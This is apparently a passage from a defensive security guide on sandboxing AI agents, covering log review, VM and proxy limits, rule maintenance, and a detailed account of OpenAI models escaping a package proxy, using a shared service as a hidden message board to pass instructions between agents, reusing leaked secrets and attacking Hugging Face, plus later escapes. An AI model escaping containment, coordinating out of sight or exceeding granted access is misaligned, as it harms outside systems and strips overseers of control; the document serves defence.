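OpenAI uses Codex's logs to fill that gap. When an alert flags unusual behaviour by Codex, a separate AI agent looks up the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any refused network requests. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. OpenAI doesn't report how often the agent's analysis is right.

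An agent that investigates incidents may find in the logs the same planted text that misled the first agent. Anthropic faced a similar risk after its phishing exercise, when staff shared the malicious prompt on the company's Slack and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a canary string, distinctive text that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt. Because of this exposure, an investigating agent should have only read access to the logs and no way to change rules or approve actions.

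### What a virtual machine hides

EDR software on the host can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. If the agent runs a hundred programs in one, only the process that runs the virtual machine is visible from the host. Companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't inspect it, and the answer was that the isolation containing Claude also kept the EDR software out.

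Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring. If a malicious package steals a file, the security team may not find out until after the theft. The export also includes only what the agent's software recorded, which might be the command that installed the package but none of the programs the package started.

Monitoring software inside the virtual machine would show activity there live, but code with administrator rights in the machine could switch it off. The egress proxy is a better place for live alerts because it runs outside the virtual machine and all permitted traffic passes through it, but it can't detect what programs do with files inside. A company that must monitor every process may need both the software and the proxy, or may prefer a container, whose processes are visible to the host but which doesn't have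 a separate kernel.

### How to read a refusal

Most of the sandbox's refusals are harmless, but the operator still has to work out whether the agent lacked a permission it needs, a tool failed to work with the sandbox, or the agent tried something it had no reason to do.

| What happened | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy refused a domain that the task needs | Missing permission | Allow that exact domain |
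| A program couldn't reach a domain on the allowlist | The program ignores the proxy | Fix the program's proxy settings |
| A command tried to open the cloud credentials | Planted instruction, malicious package or a careless search | Stop the session and investigate |
| A command contacted an address unrelated to the task | Invented address, hidden telemetry or an attempt to send data out | Find out which program made the request and why |

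Sandbox refusals can look like other bugs, and Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* catalogues examples. In one, Git can't sign a commit and reports that the developer's public key doesn't exist, when the sandbox has hidden it. The catalogue recommends allowing commands to read that one file, which isn't secret, and warns against opening the whole folder, which also holds private keys. In another, the container tool Podman lists no virtual machines even though one is running, so an agent might try to create another. Apache Magpie also uses a hook that recognises these errors and shows the agent a pointer to the right entry.

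The University of Cambridge tells its developers who use Docker's sandboxes to run `sbx policy log`, which shows what the sandbox blocked and why, and to allow a domain only if the project needs it. The agent's explanation isn't enough to justify allowing a domain, since a planted instruction can come with a plausible reason.

If a refused request looks suspicious, the operator should also check the requests that succeeded around the same time, because an agent that failed to reach an outsider's server may already have sent the same data to a permitted one. Access to a decoy is a strong sign of trouble because no task needs the decoy, but a harmless search through every file in a folder can also trigger it.

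### When to retest and remove rules

The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the rules, the agent, the sandbox software or the operating system, and on every new machine. Claude Code's version history includes two updates that changed what its sandbox allowed. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned them off in their own settings. Before version 2.1.284, the built-in proxy would connect to a permitted hostname even if the name led to an address on the user's own machine.

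An update can also invalidate a test. Until version 2.1.260, Claude Code's strict mode sandboxed the commands users typed at the `!` prompt. It now leaves them unsandboxed in most sessions, so an old test script that relies on typed commands may no longer test the sandbox.

Rules need regular review because people add permissions when something breaks and rarely remove them. Docker advises users to list the active rules with `sbx policy ls` and delete any they don't need, including Docker's own defaults. One default rule allows `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI. Google Cloud Storage, where Grok Build sent the repositories, has addresses under that domain, so this rule could have let the upload through.

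Apache Magpie gives a short reason for each permission it recommends, which makes later reviews easier. If the proxy's log shows that no request has used a rule for months, the operator can remove the rule and run the permitted task again to check that nothing breaks.

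## Judging whether the sandbox is strong enough for the model

A developer's tests cover the sandbox escapes someone has thought of, but a model that is good at finding software flaws may find others. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got past a package proxy meant to be their only way out and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

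According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had turned off its customer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In preliminary experiments afterwards, Codex's normal software and instructions cut the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. A developer who uses Codex to fix a test therefore faces a much smaller risk than OpenAI's researchers did. But one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, also runs in Codex. The normal instructions change the model's behaviour without removing its skills, and a prompt injection might reverse that change.

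### Shared services as part of the boundary

Each evaluation ran in its own container with no direct internet access. Agents installed software through a shared package service, which had internet access so that it could fetch packages. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that this service undid much of the isolation between containers. Every agent could write files to it and read what others had written, so it became a message board. Many agents logged in with the same credential, so the service treated them as one user.

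The agents built the message board with the access OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without relying on any flaw. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions that changed what other agents did. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that email, Slack or shared documents could carry such instructions between people's personal agents. A payload that hijacks an agent, combined with an agent that passes it on, would make a worm, an attack that spreads itself.

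An operator should therefore list every service the sandbox can reach and ask who can write to it, who reads from it and what it can connect to. The list should include caches, logs, bug trackers and an agent's saved memory, as well as the repository in the running example if several agents work on it.

The operator should also assume that code in the sandbox might take over one of these services. Taking over an offline package mirror would give that code very little, but an egress proxy needs internet access. A separate firewall can limit the proxy to the addresses it needs, so that code that takes over the proxy still can't connect anywhere else. The proxy should also be isolated from the developer's files and other services.

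### Layers that fail separately

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Two controls are not independent if the same flaw or stolen key defeats both.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a one in 100 chance of defeating each of two layers. If the layers are independent, its chance of defeating both is one in 10,000. But if both rely on the same kernel, and the one in 100 is the chance of finding a flaw in that kernel, its chance of defeating both is still one in 100.

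According to Anthropic's description of Cowork's virtual machine, the original design had six main isolation mechanisms, but only two worked from outside the guest kernel. Those two are the only ones that would survive if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine, so an operator who expects a model to attack the kernel should count two layers of isolation, not six.

#### Prompt patching

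A capable model can exploit known flaws most easily, so slow updates weaken every layer of the sandbox. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test machine that ran an older, stable version of Linux with all its updates installed. The machine still lacked fixes that the original developers had published, including some they had never labelled as security fixes. The company now considers a Linux distribution with rapid updates a requirement.

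Frequent updates can break things, which is a good reason to run risky agents on a machine that does little else. The owner can then update it immediately without worrying about breaking other work.

#### Separate credentials

If each sandbox has its own credential, the operator can cancel one without stopping the others and tell which agent made a request. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, after discovering that agents had compromised the package service. But Horatau points out that secrets from the compromise remained where other agents could read them. Agents later used those secrets to regain access. After a compromise, the operator should rebuild from a clean copy, empty the caches and replace every key the affected systems could reach.

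A fresh environment for each task also helps before anyone notices a problem. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection saved in an agent's memory or project files loads again each time the agent starts.

### Responding to early warnings

OpenAI had warnings well before the July break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. An outage on 4 July led to a fuller investigation, but evaluations resumed on 7 July, before the people responsible for incident response understood why the messages mattered.

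The decision in June is understandable, because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. But the target should have mattered more. An agent may attack the practice system in its task, but an attack on the sandbox's own services is a reason to stop the run, whatever the task.

OpenAI's most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed the monitoring after studying this incident, so it could perform worse on the next one.

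Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends looking for patterns across runs, because thousands of actions can each look reasonable while together they drift away from the task. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in this advice, but the agents' messages support it. Someone reading the log of one run would have seen a file written to a package store, and would have needed the combined logs to see that the agents were having a conversation.

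The tasks can also be a warning sign. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, about 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had longer to work. Hard tasks and long runs often occur together, so these figures don't separate the effects of the two. They still support setting a time limit and telling the agent to stop and report when it can't finish within the rules. A missing allowlist entry can also make an ordinary task impossible.

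### OpenAI's repairs

The technical report describes repairs to the research environment, some of which were still in progress when OpenAI published it.

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| A shared package service with internet access | Removed from the research environment; other services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Containers that shared a kernel | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
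| Reliance on one network boundary | Separate controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster of servers |
| Services that could change their own network access | Technical controls to stop them creating new routes out |
| Warnings that did not stop the runs | Round-the-clock alerts and tools for halting evaluations |
| Controls that nobody had tested against a capable attacker | Regular tests by OpenAI's own models, with tripwires to detect intruders |

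Containment failed again while this work was under way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The monitoring worked better than in July, but the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

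OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its models continually try to escape or reach the internet, and if a research model gets online, an automated system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models also stops.

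Thirty-five seconds is quick for a large research cluster, but it doesn't include the time spent noticing a problem and deciding what to do before the order to stop. In 35 seconds, a 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry about 440 MB, and an API key takes up less than a kilobyte. The stop therefore limits a long attack much better than a small leak. A script the model has already started may also keep running after the model's output ends, so operators building a similar control should also stop the sandbox's programs and cut its network connection.

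These measures apply to research. After a safety review, OpenAI's employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems. For this use, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's behaviour.

### Is better sandboxing enough?

Horatau calls the July incident an ordinary failure of security design and operations. He notes that browser makers assume an attacker will eventually break their sandbox, so they add more layers and monitoring. OpenAI instead put a model trained to find flaws into an environment that depended on its isolation holding. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, likewise argues that the real problem is telling a good sandbox from a bad one.

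Much in OpenAI's account supports this view. A shared credential, a writable shared store and dismissed alerts are familiar mistakes, and most of the fixes are familiar too. OpenAI puts more weight on the models' abilities, including their use of previously unknown flaws, but admits it could have responded to some signals earlier.

Others doubt that the usual defences will keep working. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from an ordinary virtual machine, and reported that it succeeded repeatedly, even after the researcher had updated the software. The test favoured the model somewhat, because it was explicitly told to escape and started on the host, where it may have found information that a confined agent wouldn't have. Against Firecracker, the model crashed the host but didn't escape, though the researcher thought it might have with more time.

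In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) concludes "It won't work", but he cites the same test, so this is not independent evidence. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* reaches a similar conclusion about containers, because programs can escape them through kernel flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, adds evidence from tests of stronger designs. The findings of OpenAI's own testing agents included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

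In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, which suggests poor practice. He also points to similar incidents at Anthropic, so the problem is wider than one badly placed service. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) describes a similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents under test created fake human identities. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments. Nobody can calculate a rate from these counts without knowing how many runs took place.

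Poor design explains the July incident well, but that doesn't show whether better designs would contain an agent. A sandbox also depends on every setting being correct, and the September escape came from a configuration error two months after containment had become urgent at OpenAI. An agent that tries many routes for hours is much more likely to find a rare mistake than a person who tries a few.

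The doubters have good evidence against relying on one virtual machine, but less against combining several independent layers, since Trail of Bits did not test Firecracker together with a separate firewall and live monitoring. A layered sandbox is very likely safer, but nobody has published a measurement of how much safer it is against the strongest models. OpenAI does not claim that its environments are impossible to breach.

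The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a limit that would remain even if nothing ever escaped the sandbox. In its example, a gym's booking agent could call only the permitted service but could act on other people's reservations there. Restricting which services an agent can reach therefore isn't enough, and it also needs rules on which accounts it may act on and what actions it may take.

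### Standard isolation software and custom parts

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the standard isolation software in its products had been dependable. This included gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines). In the Cowork file-upload case, a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic attributes the difference to standard isolation software having faced well-equipped attackers for much longer.

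That experience is useful, but it covers only one company's products and the failures Anthropic knew about. Anthropic also published it before the July incident and the Trail of Bits test. Software that has held up for years in ordinary use can still fail when a model spends 12 hours attacking it.

The later incidents also show that "standard" is too broad a category. OpenAI's package service was a widely used commercial product, but it exists to help trusted developers install software. The virtual machine software in the Trail of Bits test was also standard, but it supports many devices and features that a sandbox doesn't need. A better choice is software with few features, designed to hold hostile code, such as Firecracker.

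Some custom parts are unavoidable, such as the running example's check on which branch receives the push. If GitHub's branch protection is also on, a mistake in the custom check alone would not let a bad push through.

### When to add a layer, cut the network or not run the agent

How strong the sandbox needs to be depends at least on the model's skill, the data and accounts it can reach, and how quickly someone could stop a mistake.

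| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Could one flaw or one stolen key defeat every protection? | Add a layer that works differently, such as a firewall outside the virtual machine |
| Can a supporting service reach something that the agent must not? | Remove the service, replace it with a fixed offline copy or restrict it separately |
| Can all the downloads happen before the agent starts? | Remove network access while the agent works |
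| Is the model very good at finding flaws, or does the task involve attacking software? | Use a separate machine with no valuable data, no live internet and a short time limit |
| Could serious damage happen before anyone noticed? | Require approval for the dangerous actions, or don't run the agent unattended |
| Would a complete escape cause harm that the operator can't accept? | Don't run the agent there |

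An agent's loop has to reach the model, so an operator can't remove all network access from the sandbox while the loop runs inside it. The operator can move the loop outside the sandbox, as Anthropic did with Cowork, or leave a single route to the model provider and keep the proxy's checks on that route.

For the original task in the running example, a microVM with a strict proxy is reasonable. The developer is using an ordinary coding model with its normal safeguards, the cloud credentials are outside the sandbox, and the repository token can change only one project. Installing the package first would remove two destinations from the proxy's allowlist, and a one-hour time limit would have little downside. The developer should also update Docker and the laptop's operating system before starting.

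The answer changes if the developer asks a model that specialises in security to search the same project for exploitable flaws. The agent would then need tools for building and testing attacks, and the laptop would hold valuable credentials just outside the virtual machine. The developer would do better to use a spare computer with no accounts on it, copy the code across, disconnect the network and run the model locally. If the model is available only over the internet, the developer has to keep one controlled route to it open, which leaves more risk.

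Anyone considering a riskier run should write down why they expect the sandbox to hold, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A developer's version could fit on a page and name the worst outcome, the layers that would all have to fail for it to happen, and the person who would stop the run.

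If nobody can complete that page convincingly, the operator can give the job to a less capable model, use invented data or have a person do it. Anthropic made a similar decision about a whole model in April 2026, when it judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. The company expects that it will become appropriate to release models with similar abilities more widely as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards improve.
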